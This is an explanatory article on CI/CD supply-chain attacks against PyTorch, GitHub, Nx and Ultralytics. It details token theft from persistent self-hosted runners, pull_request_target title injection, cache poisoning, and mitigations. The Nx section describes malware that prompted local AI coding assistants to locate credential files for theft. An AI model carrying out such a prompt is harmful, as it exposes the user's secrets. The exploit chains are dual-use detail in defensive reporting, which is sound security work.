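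CircleCI also suggested accepting connections only from known network addresses, as Rapid7 had after the Codecov breach. This would probably have helped, because the attacker connected through commercial data centres and a VPN, which hides a user's address.

Customers can also avoid giving the provider their secrets at all. Gergely points to Buildkite, a CI service whose customers run builds on their own infrastructure, so it doesn't store their secrets or source code. Its chief executive, Keith Pitt, told him that Buildkite still receives commit messages, branch names and build logs. Customers who use GitHub's self-hosted runners keep a secret out of GitHub's store only if they also store it elsewhere.

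## PyTorch, 2023: self-hosted runners that persist between jobs

An organisation that runs builds on its own machines can keep its secrets out of a CI provider's database, but it must then isolate jobs from one another itself. PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library, had not done so in August 2023. Two security researchers, Adnan Khan and John Stawinski, started by correcting a typo and eventually obtained credentials that could publish PyTorch releases. They reported the flaw to Meta, where PyTorch began. Stawinski published his account on 11 January 2024, the date given in *pytorch github misconfiguration* (2024), a record of the case by the security company Wiz.

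### How a typo fix opened the machines

PyTorch had more than 70 workflows and typically ran over ten an hour. Some jobs ran on GitHub's hosted runners and others on self-hosted machines, several of which had names suggesting they tested PyTorch on AMD graphics processors. GitHub advises against using self-hosted runners with public repositories, but PyTorch did so anyway, probably because it needed to test the library on particular hardware.

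Two of GitHub's default settings combined to expose these machines. One requires a maintainer to approve the workflows on a pull request before they run, but only if its author has never contributed to the repository. GitHub (2021) introduced the approval rule in April 2021 after people had abused its service by running their own programs through pull requests. The default is reasonable for hosted runners, where a fork's job holds nothing worth stealing and a stranger can at most waste computing time. But it was also the only thing that stopped the public from running code on self-hosted runners.

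Self-hosted runners are also persistent by default. A background program started by one job can keep running after the job ends, and changes to files remain for the next job. GitHub (2021) had offered ephemeral runners since September of that year, and owners could create one by adding one option to the set-up command. The runners that the researchers found at PyTorch almost two years later were persistent.

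GitHub also lets any workflow in a repository use the repository's self-hosted runners unless the owner restricts them. Since a fork's pull request brings its own version of the workflow file, a stranger can change the line that selects the runner. So a project with a persistent runner attached for other work is exposed even if it tests outsiders' code only on GitHub-hosted machines.

The researchers could learn most of this from public records. They used Gato, a tool that Khan and colleagues at the security company Praetorian had written to search workflow files and logs for self-hosted runners. A log that shows the runner cleaning up an old copy of the repository almost always means the machine has run earlier jobs. PyTorch's past pull requests showed that previous contributors' workflows ran without approval.

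They then submitted a fix for a typo in one of PyTorch's text files. Once a maintainer merged it, GitHub counted the sender as a contributor, and the project's machines would run code from that person's next pull request without approval.

### From a foothold to another job's token

The next pull request changed a workflow to run on three of PyTorch's machines, two Linux and one Windows, and to install a program on each. The researchers marked the pull request as a draft so that GitHub would not notify the maintainers.

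The program was a second copy of GitHub's runner software, registered to a private organisation that the researchers controlled. Runner software fetches jobs from GitHub and executes them, so the researchers could now send commands to PyTorch's machines as jobs. Security software was unlikely to flag a program that was already in use there. A firewall would not have helped much either, because every self-hosted runner has to be able to reach GitHub, according to GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines*, and the researchers' runner used the same servers as the real one.

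On a hosted runner, GitHub would have discarded the researchers' program along with the machine when the job ended. PyTorch's self-hosted runners persisted between jobs, so an outsider's job was not isolated from the jobs that followed it. The researchers also had administrator rights on at least one of the machines.

The researchers still had no useful credential, because GitHub had given the fork's job a read-only token and no secrets, as it normally does, so they waited for one of PyTorch's own jobs to run on the same machine. A periodic PyTorch workflow used a `GITHUB_TOKEN` with extensive write permissions, and `actions/checkout` had saved the token in the repository's Git configuration file. The researchers read it from that file while the job was running. This was possible because PyTorch ran outsiders' jobs and trusted jobs on the same machine, and GitHub's rule limits only what an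 outsider's job receives.

The separate temporary file that `actions/checkout` has used since version 6 would not have stopped an intruder with administrator rights on the machine. Limiting the token's permissions would have protected the repository better. In new organisations, GitHub gives the GITHUB_TOKEN only read access to code and packages by default. If every trusted job on PyTorch's machines had held such a token, the researchers could not have used one to change the repository. However, developers can give an individual workflow more access, and some workflows need it.

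The researchers first used the stolen token to delete the logs of their own pull request's jobs. Then, to prove what they could do, Stawinski added his name to the title of PyTorch's latest release on GitHub. He could instead have attached a malicious program and told users to download it. The token expired when its job ended, but PyTorch ran so many jobs that the researchers could always steal another.

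### From one repository's token to the release keys

The most valuable secrets were in jobs that did not run on the compromised machines. A weekly workflow on a hosted runner used two personal access tokens belonging to PyTorch's bots. To get these tokens, the researchers needed GitHub to run their code inside that workflow.

The stolen GITHUB_TOKEN had permission to start workflows. GitHub does not let such a token change workflow files, but the weekly workflow called a script stored elsewhere in the repository. The researchers put an altered script on a new branch and started the workflow on that branch. GitHub ran the job on a clean virtual machine with its usual secrets. The altered script printed both tokens to the log in encrypted form, which log masking could not recognise. The researchers decrypted their copy, cancelled the run and deleted the log.

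Using a clean machine did not protect the secrets, because the same job received them and ran the hostile script. PyTorch had not restricted the secrets to reviewed code, so a job on any branch that someone with a write token had created received them. A protected environment would have blocked this step if the reviewer had looked at the branch.

The two personal access tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories in PyTorch's GitHub organisation, with administrator rights over several, according to SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain*. Many of the repositories were private. A GITHUB_TOKEN would have given access to only one repository.

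The two stolen tokens also offered a way around code review. PyTorch protected its main branch from direct pushes, but one token belonged to a bot that could write a change, and the other to a different bot that could approve it. A third bot merged approved changes on request. Requiring a second party's approval gave little protection here because one job held both parties' credentials.

The researchers used a similar method to steal AWS keys belonging to another of the project's automated accounts. These keys could upload files to the storage where PyTorch kept releases, and because they were stored keys, they worked from any computer. If PyTorch had used OIDC tokens and configured AWS to accept only jobs from the main branch, AWS would probably have refused a job running on the researchers' branch.

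The researchers inferred the last part of the chain from permissions, since they did not publish a false release or change the main branch. Past pull requests suggested that the route through the bots would work. The researchers confirmed that they could write to the AWS storage, but they did not know who downloaded releases from it. Despite these uncertainties, the stolen tokens gave them several independent ways to reach PyTorch's users. They left other keys untouched because they wanted to report the flaw quickly.

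### The argument over the fix

The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme on 9 August 2023. Meta passed it to the responsible team the next day but had no news when the researchers asked in September. On 16 October, Meta told them it considered the issue mitigated, and they disagreed the same day. They complained again on 7 December, and Meta answered that only the payment was still delayed. On 15 December, Meta awarded them $5,000, plus 10% because the payment was late, and explained what PyTorch had changed.

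Another researcher, Marcus Young, had run his own code on a PyTorch runner earlier in 2023 and received $10,000 for it. He had not collected credentials, so his report may have looked like a problem with one machine. Khan and Stawinski went further partly because they had seen companies respond vaguely to reports that showed only access to a runner. Still, PyTorch had been warned that outsiders could get in, and in August the route was either still open or open again.

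Stawinski thought any public project with self-hosted runners should require approval for every outside contributor's workflows, but PyTorch added several other controls instead. He conceded that he and Khan had not examined the new controls closely enough to judge them, and they turned down Meta's offer of a call to discuss them. Their objection in October is therefore weak evidence that the fix failed.

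PyTorch also had a practical reason to resist approving every outsider's run by hand. It had about 3,500 contributors, so this would have taken up a lot of maintainers' time. People who approve dozens of harmless requests a day are also likely to stop reading them. Isolating outsiders' jobs would be better than relying on manual approval, provided the isolation works.

### The same mistake at GitHub

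Khan had found the same weakness at GitHub a month earlier, which suggests the cause was not just a machine-learning project's limited knowledge of build security. The affected repository was `actions/runner-images`, which contains the source for the disk images that GitHub's hosted runners start from. Microsoft's Azure Pipelines, another build service, also uses those images.

From February to July 2023, GitHub built images for this repository on persistent self-hosted runners, with the default approval setting. GitHub's documentation had warned against using such runners on public repositories since the company introduced them. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* describes how Khan became a contributor by correcting a single character, a change GitHub merged on 20 July. The next day he sent a pull request shortly before the nightly build, put his own runner software on GitHub's machines,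 and read the nightly job's token from disk. The token had full write access to the repository.

Khan also found administrator credentials for the system that managed GitHub's virtual Macs, and Azure credentials for the storage that held finished test images. He checked that he could reach the Mac system's login page from the runner but did not log in. He lost one foothold because he had accidentally installed it inside the folder that held the repository's code, and the runner deleted it when it cleaned that folder for the next job. The copies he had put outside that folder on other machines survived, because the cleanup did not return the whole machine to a known state.

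Khan reported the flaw on 22 July, and GitHub began to fix it on the 25th. He kept his access until the 26th, five days in all, although GitHub had his report for most of that time. GitHub rated the flaw critical and paid him $20,000 in November. In *welcome to my blog there is more to come*, Khan (2023) quotes his original summary, which gives "non-restricted and non-ephemeral self-hosted runners" as the cause.

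Hosted runners' main protection is that GitHub starts each job on a new machine, but with a malicious image, every new machine would have started out infected. Khan thought it very likely that he could have got altered code into the images, because the repository changed quickly and GitHub released new images every week. He did not try, and he acknowledges that only GitHub knows whether a later check would have stopped him. He was also unsure whether customers used the images that these jobs built. He did show that the hosted runners' maintainers had overlooked GitHub's own warning.

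Khan and Stawinski then looked for the same weakness elsewhere and, according to SecurityWeek, identified thousands of exposed repositories. In its summary of their later conference talk, Praetorian says the campaign led to dozens of reports and more than $250,000 in rewards, and blames "insecure defaults" in GitHub's security model.

### What GitHub's approval settings cover now

The setting that Khan and Stawinski got around is still the default. GitHub now offers public projects three choices, and warns in its documentation that a malicious user could get past the first two with "a simple typo or other innocuous change".

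| Setting | Whose workflows need approval | Effect of one merged typo fix |
|---|---|---|
| First-time contributors who are new to GitHub | people with a new account and no merged change in the repository | removes the need for approval |
| First-time contributors (the default) | people with no merged change in the repository | removes the need for approval |
| All external contributors | everyone outside the project and its organisation | none |

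GitHub says it designed these policies to limit computing time on its hosted runners. It tells owners of self-hosted runners to follow its other security advice whichever setting they choose. `pull_request_target` workflows always run, with or without approval.

Requiring approval for all external contributors would have stopped both demonstrations from running without review, but a maintainer would still have to read the pull request carefully. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the changes, especially those in the workflow folder. But a build also runs test scripts, configuration files and install scripts from other folders, and Khan had put his own commands in a script whose name suggested a routine code check. He admits that an attacker could hide something similar in a large and otherwise useful contribution.

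In *How We Executed a Critical Supply Chain Attack on PyTorch*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) suggested a smaller change to the website, a button that approves one run without giving the contributor any future rights. Under GitHub's documented rule, a contributor gains the exemption when a maintainer merges a change, so a warning might be more useful at that point. The maintainer who accepted Khan's correction was only agreeing that a character was wrong. Khan says that accepting it was in no way a failure by GitHub's staff.

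A newer safeguard in `actions/checkout` does not prevent this attack. GitHub (2026) made version 7 block fetching a fork's code in the most common kinds of pwn request, but did not change its behavior in ordinary `pull_request` workflows, which Khan and Stawinski used.

Owners can also control which jobs reach a machine. GitHub lets organisations group self-hosted runners, choose which repositories may use each group, and forbid individual repositories from adding runners. If PyTorch had reserved some machines for trusted workflows, an outsider could not have waited on those machines for a privileged token. Khan also mentions restrictions on particular workflows, but in 2023 he found them new and hard to configure.

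### What an ephemeral runner fixes, and what it leaves open

An ephemeral runner would have stopped the PyTorch attack early. GitHub assigns such a runner one job and then removes it from the list of available runners. The researchers' program would have shared the machine only with their own pull request's job, which had a read-only token and no secrets, and no trusted job would have run there afterward. GitHub now recommends ephemeral runners for systems that automatically add and remove self-hosted machines with demand, and advises against persistent ones in those systems.

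This protection depends on the owner cleaning the machine. GitHub stops sending jobs to the runner but does not erase the owner's disk, so the owner has to automate that step. If the automation only registers the same machine again, the intruder's program is still running on it, even though the new runner is labelled ephemeral. GitHub gives a similar warning about reusing hardware for just-in-time runners, which the owner creates through GitHub's API to run a single job each.

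Destroying a persistent runner after each job is less reliable than registering it as ephemeral, because GitHub may send it another job while it is shutting down. Any process left running by the first job could then read the second job's secrets. GitHub assigns an ephemeral runner only one job.

Virtual machines are fairly easy to erase and replace. A physical machine with a particular graphics processor is harder to reset, because the owner may have to reinstall its operating system between jobs or run each job in a virtual machine that can use the processor. This probably makes persistent runners most tempting for projects like PyTorch, which need special hardware and accept code from many outsiders.

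Even if the owner properly erases a machine after each job, it may be inside a company network. During its single job, a stranger's code can try to reach internal services or request a cloud role's credentials from the metadata service. Khan's runner could reach the system that managed GitHub's virtual Macs, even within a single job. He needed a later job's secrets to log in, but he could have used a service with no password immediately. Ephemeral registration doesn't address this problem, but keeping outsiders' jobs on a separate network does.

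There is also some evidence that ephemeral runners have failed in practice. Khan says he and Stawinski later exploited some that ran under Actions Runner Controller, which creates runners in Kubernetes. GitHub recommends it to organisations that already use Kubernetes. Khan doesn't explain how the attacks worked, so it's unclear whether the fault was in the controller, its configuration, or what the runner could reach. His claim is enough to show that "ephemeral" alone is a poor description of how well a job is isolated.

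An ephemeral runner does not isolate the steps of a single job from one another. Destroying the machine after a build would not have recovered the secrets that the altered Codecov script had already sent out.

Investigators can also lose evidence when an ephemeral runner is deleted. GitHub recommends sending the runner's own log files to outside storage before deploying ephemeral runners. In both 2023 demonstrations, the intruders used a stolen token to delete job logs from GitHub, so it would also help to keep copies of those logs where a job's token can't be used to delete them.

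If a public project must have self-hosted runners, OWASP recommends combining three measures: requiring approval for all external contributors, reviewing each proposed run, and using ephemeral runners that are destroyed afterwards. The first two would have obstructed the initial pull request, and the third would have kept its code from persisting on the runner if a reviewer had missed something.

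### Attackers who register the runner themselves

By late 2025, criminals were using runner software to keep control of computers they had already broken into. Zscaler, a security company, compared the September and November 2025 versions of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages. Only the November version had a way to stay on a machine, which was to use self-hosted GitHub Actions runners.

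According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the worm tried to add a workflow that registered the infected machine as a self-hosted runner. The attackers could then run commands on the machine by opening a discussion on GitHub. The worm also published stolen credentials in new public GitHub repositories, so both the commands and the credentials passed through a site that developers' computers contact all day. SiliconANGLE (2025) also reported that the attackers registered infected machines as runners to keep remote access. *How threat actors are using self-hosted GitHub Actions runners as backdoors* (Pellitteri and Lo Prete, 2026), written for the security company Sysdig in January 2026, discusses the same technique.

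Khan and Stawinski had likewise chosen GitHub's runner software in 2023 because its traffic was unlikely to stand out. The worm, however, did not need a project with badly configured runners. It could infect a developer's computer during a package installation and turn it into a runner. A company that had never used self-hosted runners could therefore have one without knowing it, and its rules for the runners it knew about would not have applied.

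## Nx, 2025: pull_request_target gives outsiders the project's rights

The researchers who broke into PyTorch's machines had to wait there for a trusted job before they could steal a token with write access. The `pull_request_target` trigger can remove that wait, because GitHub gives the project's own token to a job that a stranger starts by opening a pull request. In August 2025, an attacker used this trigger to steal the publishing key of Nx, an open-source tool for building large software projects.

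### Why GitHub created a privileged trigger

An outsider's pull request from a fork gets only a read-only token, which doesn't let a workflow label the pull request or reply to it. GitHub added `pull_request_target` in 2020 so that workflows could do this. Its announcement gave labelling and commenting as examples, according to the summary in Plushcap's *GitHub Actions improvements for fork and pull request workflows*. Maintainers also use the trigger for authenticated checks, in which a job logs in to another service with a secret and reports the result on the pull request.

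A `pull_request_target` job can use the project's token and secrets and restore files from the main branch's cache. Unless the workflow specifies otherwise, `actions/checkout` fetches the default branch, which also supplies the workflow file. The outsider therefore decides when the job runs and writes the pull request's title and description, but supplies none of the code. When maintainers undermine this protection, they usually do so by running the outsider's code or inserting the title or description into a script.

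### Running the stranger's code

Suppose a project's tests download a component from a password-protected private registry. Under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, the tests fail for every outside contributor because the job has no access to secrets. A maintainer switches to `pull_request_target`, which makes the password available but tests the project's existing code instead of the proposed change. So the maintainer configures `actions/checkout` to fetch the code from the pull request. The tests now work, but they also run anything the contributor has put in the test script, with access to the project's token and secrets.

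GitHub explains that fetching a pull request's code becomes dangerous only when a later step runs something from the downloaded files. A workflow could safely fetch a pull request and count its changed lines, for instance. But `actions/checkout` normally puts the files in the folder where later commands run, and build tools load scripts and settings from that folder. A maintainer who adds `npm install` a year later may not realise that it runs a stranger's code.

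GitHub suggests splitting the work between two workflows. An ordinary `pull_request` workflow runs the tests without secrets and saves the results as an artifact. When it finishes, a second workflow reads the artifact and posts a comment using a token with write access. This works well for reporting results, but it does not help when the tests need a password, because the first workflow still has no access to secrets.

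### Pasting the stranger's text into a script

A privileged workflow can be vulnerable even if it never fetches the pull request's code. This sketch prints a pull request's title:

```yaml
on: pull_request_target
jobs:
  title:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: echo "Title is ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
```

GitHub replaces the expression in double braces with the title before it starts the shell. The shell therefore receives a single script in which nothing separates the maintainer's text from the stranger's. Quotation marks around the expression do not help, because the title can contain a closing quotation mark and because the shell runs some commands even inside double quotes.

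A safer version passes the title as an environment variable:

```yaml
on: pull_request
permissions: {}
jobs:
  title:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - env:
          TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
        run: echo "Title is $TITLE"
```

The script's text is now the same for every pull request. The shell looks up the variable when it runs the command and treats the value as plain text, whatever characters it contains. The protection ends if a later command passes the value to something that interprets it as code, such as another shell.

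The rewrite also changes the trigger and removes the token's permissions, so a remaining mistake would give an attacker very little. But under `pull_request`, GitHub runs the stranger's version of the workflow file, so he could edit the title check so that it always passes. A project that wants to prevent this can keep `pull_request_target` and rely on the environment variable and the empty permissions.

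### Comments and follow-up workflows

The `workflow_run` trigger, which starts one workflow when another finishes, also gives a job the project's rights. The second workflow in GitHub's split design uses this trigger. If that workflow runs a program from the first workflow's artifact instead of just reading it, the stranger's code still gets the write token. GitHub therefore tells maintainers to treat artifacts from other workflows as untrusted data.

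Some projects use the `issue_comment` trigger to let a maintainer start tests that need secrets by commenting a command on a pull request. Since anyone can comment on a public project, the workflow has to check who wrote the command. Even then, the outsider who opened the pull request may be able to change the code after the maintainer reads it and before the job fetches it, unless the workflow fetches the exact commit the maintainer reviewed.

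### A title check with no secrets in it

On the afternoon of 21 August 2025, the Nx team merged a workflow that checked whether pull request titles followed the project's format. The workflow used `pull_request_target` and printed the title much as the first sketch does. The team's security advisory gives a detailed timeline in US Eastern time. OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025) reproduces the advisory in a public database of flaws and malicious packages.

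Just over six hours after the merge, someone posted on X that the workflow had an injection flaw. The team noticed the post the following afternoon and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour, at 3:45 PM. It then turned on CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding flaws in code. CodeQL reported nothing critical, but the flawed file was already gone from the main branch.

The Nx team knew that a pull request title could run commands, but "did not fully understand how this would compromise any secrets", because the title check did not use any. The team had overlooked GitHub's warning that `pull_request_target` also supplies a privileged `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

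After Nx removed the title-check workflow from its main branch, an outsider could still run it by sending a pull request to at least one old branch that still contained the file. At that time, GitHub took a `pull_request_target` workflow from the branch that the pull request proposed to change, and whoever opens a pull request chooses that branch. The old branch must have picked up the file during the 23 hours when the file was on the main branch, perhaps because a developer had started new work from there.

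### From a title to the npm token

On 24 August, two days after the repair, an attacker did exactly that. *S1ngularity*, Nx's post-mortem (Strumpflohner, 2025), describes how commands in the pull request's title stole the job's GITHUB_TOKEN. The token could write to the whole repository because Nx still had GitHub's old read-and-write default. GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but didn't change the settings of existing ones.

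The attacker could not use the token to change Nx's main branch, which was protected against direct pushes, so they created a new branch and replaced a script that the publishing workflow ran. Nx's developers could start that workflow by hand through a trigger called `workflow_dispatch`, and a program with a suitable token can do the same through GitHub's API. GitHub generally prevents one job's token from starting other workflows, but it makes an exception for this trigger. The attacker started the publishing workflow on the new branch. The job received the npm token, as it would for a real release, and the altered script sent it to an outside web address.

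Khan and Stawinski had used almost the same method on PyTorch two years earlier. Nx had kept the npm token away from forks, but the publishing workflow could read it when run from any branch of Nx's own repository. Storing the token in a protected environment limited to the main branch would have kept it away from the attacker's branch.

The attacker opened the pull request at 5:04 PM, and by 5:11 someone had deleted the record of the publishing run. The pull request had also disappeared, so Nx pieced together the events from GitHub's audit log. The team had to infer several steps, but it also reproduced the attack, which makes its account fairly convincing. The advisory and the post-mortem differ slightly about the altered script. According to the advisory, the attacker's commit existed 14 minutes before the pull request, while Strumpflohner writes in the post-mortem that the attacker used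 the stolen token to create the branch. Both can be true if the attacker prepared the commit in a fork and later created a branch in Nx's repository that pointed to it.

### Four hours of malicious releases

The attacker published nothing for two days. If somebody had noticed the deleted run in the audit log and revoked the npm token in that time, the theft would have done no further harm.

The attacker began publishing malicious versions to npm at 6:32 PM on 26 August. Over about two hours, they released eight versions of the main `nx` package and one or two versions each of seven related packages. A user reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30 PM, but nobody on the team saw the report until 9:58 PM. npm removed most of the packages at 10:44 PM, a little over four hours after the first release, which matches the four hours given in the post-mortem. But two of the related packages, `@nx/key`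 and `@nx/enterprise-cloud`, remained available until 6:20 the next morning, almost 12 hours after their release.

Nx's recent genuine releases carried provenance, a signed record of the repository and build that produced a package. The malicious versions had none, so the team knew they had not come from its build pipeline. But npm installs packages that lack provenance, so users were protected only if they checked for it themselves. Nx required two-factor authentication to log in to an account, but the token could publish without it.

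Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code, installed the newest `nx` package to find out its version number. Opening the editor that evening was enough to run the malicious install script.

### What the malware took from developers' machines

The script searched the computer for text files and credentials. Wiz's *s1ngularity* lists cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, and SSH keys, which open remote servers, among the targets. The script also tried to use any AI coding tools it found, including the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q. It prompted them to search the file system for configuration files and similar text, and to save a list of the locations. The prompt did not ask for the files' contents, so the AI tools only located files, which the script then stole. Such tools were probably convenient for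 the attacker because a developer may already have allowed them to browse the disk.

The script then used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository in the victim's account and put the stolen data there, encoded in a form that outsiders could decode. According to BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package*, Wiz's researchers found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 files in thousands of these repositories. The researchers could count only what they could find and test, and some victims may have deleted their repositories first.

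GitHub began hiding the repositories at about 5 AM on 27 August, more than ten hours after the first malicious release. Anyone could have copied the contents by then. In a second wave, somebody used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public and rename them, according to a Wiz update quoted in DevOps.com's *Malicious Nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack*. The tokens had been public, so almost anyone could have used them, and Wiz did not know whether this was the original attacker.

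### Which of Nx's repairs would have worked

On 27 August, five days after the first repair, Nx updated every old branch that still contained the title check, which finally closed the attacker's route.

Nx also replaced its npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts an OIDC token from a named workflow instead of a stored key. With this in place, the attacker would have had no key to use two days later, but the altered script could probably have requested an OIDC token and published a malicious version directly, perhaps even with valid provenance. Nx's other new rule addresses this by requiring a person to approve each release with a second factor, which a script on a runner can't supply.

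As a third measure, Nx now requires approval before workflows run on pull requests from any outsider. That setting does not hold back `pull_request_target` workflows, so the crafted title would still have taken effect. Cloud Posse, a company that builds cloud infrastructure, had also relied on this setting. It removed a `pull_request_target` workflow from its documentation repository after a researcher reported it. Its *Security Update* admits how easy it is to assume that maintainer approval covers this trigger too.

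### GitHub's guidance from 2021

In 2021, four years before the Nx theft, GitHub Security Lab warned that fetching an untrusted pull request in a `pull_request_target` workflow could expose secrets or write access, according to Socket, a company that monitors open-source packages for attacks. The flaw at Nx was instead the use of untrusted text in a script, which the lab has covered in separate advice.

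Following that advice would have prevented the theft, but a maintainer has to know it exists before writing a workflow, and the unsafe version works normally in testing. Nx had regular security audits and required code reviews, but they did not stop the unsafe title check from being added. The read-only default of 2023 would have stopped the attacker from creating a branch or starting the publishing workflow, without anyone having to read a warning, but Nx's repository was too old to receive it automatically.

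### December 2025: the workflow comes from the default branch

Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has loaded `pull_request_target` workflows only from the repository's default branch, whichever branch the pull request targets. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) says the change was made because attackers had exploited outdated workflows that maintainers believed they had fixed. That description fits the Nx attack, though the document does not name Nx.

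This rule would have stopped the Nx attack on 24 August. The title check was gone from the main branch by then, so GitHub would have found no such workflow to run. The rule also saves maintainers from repairing every old branch. But it would not have stopped an attacker who acted sooner, because the flawed workflow was on the main branch for 23 hours, and a public post about it was up for the last 17 of them.

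### June 2026: actions/checkout refuses a fork's code

Version 7 of `actions/checkout`, released on 18 June 2026, refuses to fetch a fork's pull request in the workflows where pwn requests most often occur. It stops with an error if the author has pointed it at the fork's repository or at the pull request's own commits. GitHub lists several gaps, and its documentation adds one more:

| How a privileged workflow obtains outside code | What version 7 does |
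|---|---|
| `actions/checkout` fetches the fork's code under `pull_request_target` | refuses |
| `actions/checkout` fetches the fork's code under `workflow_run`, after a pull request's workflow | refuses |
| `actions/checkout` fetches the fork's code under `issue_comment` | allows |
| `actions/checkout` fetches an unrelated outside repository | allows |
| a shell command fetches the pull request with Git or GitHub's command-line tool | not involved |
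| a step downloads an artifact that the fork's code produced | not involved |

Version 7 of `actions/checkout` would not have stopped the Nx attack. The attacker put commands in the pull request's title, and the vulnerable workflow could run them without fetching the fork's code. The publishing workflow then ran on a branch of Nx's own repository, which version 7 treats as trusted. The new check addresses the other common mistake, in which a maintainer points `actions/checkout` at the pull request to get the tests working.

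GitHub lets maintainers turn the check off by setting `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, because some workflows need both a fork's code and the project's secrets. GitHub's examples are coverage reports that depend on a private registry and authenticated checks on the proposed changes. It chose the option's name so that reviewers and scanning tools would spot it. This is a reasonable compromise, since without an official option a maintainer could fetch the code with a shell command, which is harder to spot. But someone whose build has just failed may copy the option from the error's discussion page without checking whether a later step runs the code.

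GitHub planned to add the check to older supported versions on 16 July, but Andrea Griffiths, who writes a newsletter for developers, reports that it arrived on 20 July. Workflows that refer to a movable label such as `actions/checkout@v4` received it automatically. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) confirms this and notes that GitHub left out version 1.

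Projects that had pinned `actions/checkout` to an exact hash did not get the new check and have to update the action themselves. Because pinning also blocks security fixes, it works best with a tool that proposes updates.

The check also raised some false alarms. After certain kinds of merge, the newest commit on the main branch is the same commit that was in the pull request. The check matched that commit to the fork and could refuse an ordinary checkout of code the project had already accepted. GitHub's *skip running unsafe pr check if input is default* fixed this by applying the check only when the workflow's author has specified a repository or commit to fetch.

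### December 2026: public projects have to ask for the trigger

GitHub's latest change goes further. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announces that from that date, public repositories will not run `pull_request_target` workflows unless their owners have explicitly allowed them. GitHub postponed the change from 2 November and scheduled two two-hour trial blocks in November so that maintainers could see which workflows would fail. Private repositories are not affected, and the new default does not replace a policy an owner has already set.

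Of these changes, this one would have had the best chance of stopping the Nx theft at the start. The new title check would have failed on its first run, with an error naming the trigger. The developer would then have had to either allow a privileged trigger or switch to `pull_request`, which was enough for reading a title. The change would not have helped if Nx had already allowed the trigger for another purpose. Owners can reduce that risk by allowing the trigger only for particular workflow files.

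The block is part of a set of controls that GitHub (2026) introduced in June to let owners decide who may start workflows and with which triggers. For example, GitHub's *workflow execution protections* suggests letting only maintainers start workflows by hand. This rule might have stopped the Nx attack at a later step, because the attacker started the publishing workflow with a job's token and not as a maintainer. It would depend on how GitHub classifies such a token under the rule.

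In late July, GitHub also began to hold any public-repository workflow run it considers suspicious until someone with write access approves it. GitHub has not published its criteria, so it is impossible to tell whether it would have held Nx's publishing run. TechRepublic reports that GitHub designed this measure mainly against intruders who use stolen credentials to push malicious workflow files.

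None of these changes stops a maintainer from inserting a stranger's text into a script. If the workflow runs on `issue_comment`, or if the owner has allowed `pull_request_target`, the shell will still run commands embedded in a comment or title. The damage then depends on the token's permissions and on what else it can trigger. The 2026 theft from the security scanner Trivy also began with a `pull_request_target` workflow, and the attacker took a credential with access well beyond one repository.

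## Ultralytics, 2024: a poisoned build cache reaches the release job

In December 2024, an attacker inserted a cryptocurrency miner into four releases of Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. The first two came from the project's own release job. The attacker's code got into that job through the build cache, which keeps files after the machine that produced them is gone.

### How a cache connects separate jobs

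At the end of a job, a caching step saves a folder in GitHub's storage under a key, a name set in the workflow. A later job that uses the same key restores the folder.

The cache key often combines the operating system's name with a hash of the project's lockfile, which lists the exact version of every dependency. Because the hash covers only the lockfile, it does not verify the cached files. On a public project, anyone can read the lockfile and compute the key. In an attack called cache poisoning, someone who can also save files under that key gets a later job to unpack them, even though nobody has reviewed them and they are not in the repository.

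GitHub limits the danger by giving each branch its own cache. GitHub says a job searches its own branch's cache first, then the default branch's if it finds nothing suitable. According to a reply in a GitHub discussion, reproduced by Lightrun, a job on another branch can read the default branch's cache but not write to it, so nobody can plant files for a more critical branch without first merging a change.

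Jobs started by `pull_request_target` were an exception, because they run in the context of the default branch. Until June 2026 they could also write to that branch's cache, so a stranger whose code ran in one of these jobs could leave files there for the release job.

Restricting the job's GITHUB_TOKEN did not help, because the runner saves caches with a different credential. GitHub acknowledges in its proposal for better cache isolation that every workflow run receives this credential automatically, whatever permissions the workflow sets. A job that could not publish a package or push a commit could therefore still pass files through the cache to a job that could.

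| Job | Restores from | Can save to |
|---|---|---|
| `push` to the default branch | default branch | default branch |
| `push` to another branch | its own branch, then the default branch | its own branch |
| `pull_request` from a fork | its own pull request, then the default branch | its own pull request at most |
| `pull_request_target` or `issue_comment`, before 26 June 2026 | default branch | default branch |
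| `pull_request_target` or `issue_comment`, since then | default branch | nowhere |

### From a branch name to a release

On 4 December 2024, the GitHub user openimbot opened two draft pull requests against Ultralytics, according to Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* that the pull requests triggered a `pull_request_target` workflow, which ran the fork's code and pasted the fork's branch name into a shell script. A branch name can contain commands, just as a pull request's title can.

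Ultralytics had already been warned. Nesbitt writes that the project patched the injection bug in August 2024 and reintroduced it ten days after the advisory. Wiz says the earlier report covered a similar flaw in another of the company's repositories.

The attacker used the privileged job to poison a cache entry. The release workflow later restored that entry, built a package containing the miner, and published it as version 8.3.41 on PyPI, where most Python programmers get their packages. On 5 December a developer warned users on GitHub, and Ultralytics appears to have paused its automatic releases to investigate, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*.

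Wiz reports that a later release, meant to repair the damage, was also malicious. This was probably version 8.3.42, which came from the same release workflow. Deleting a bad package from PyPI does not clear the project's cache on GitHub, so the next build can reuse the same files.

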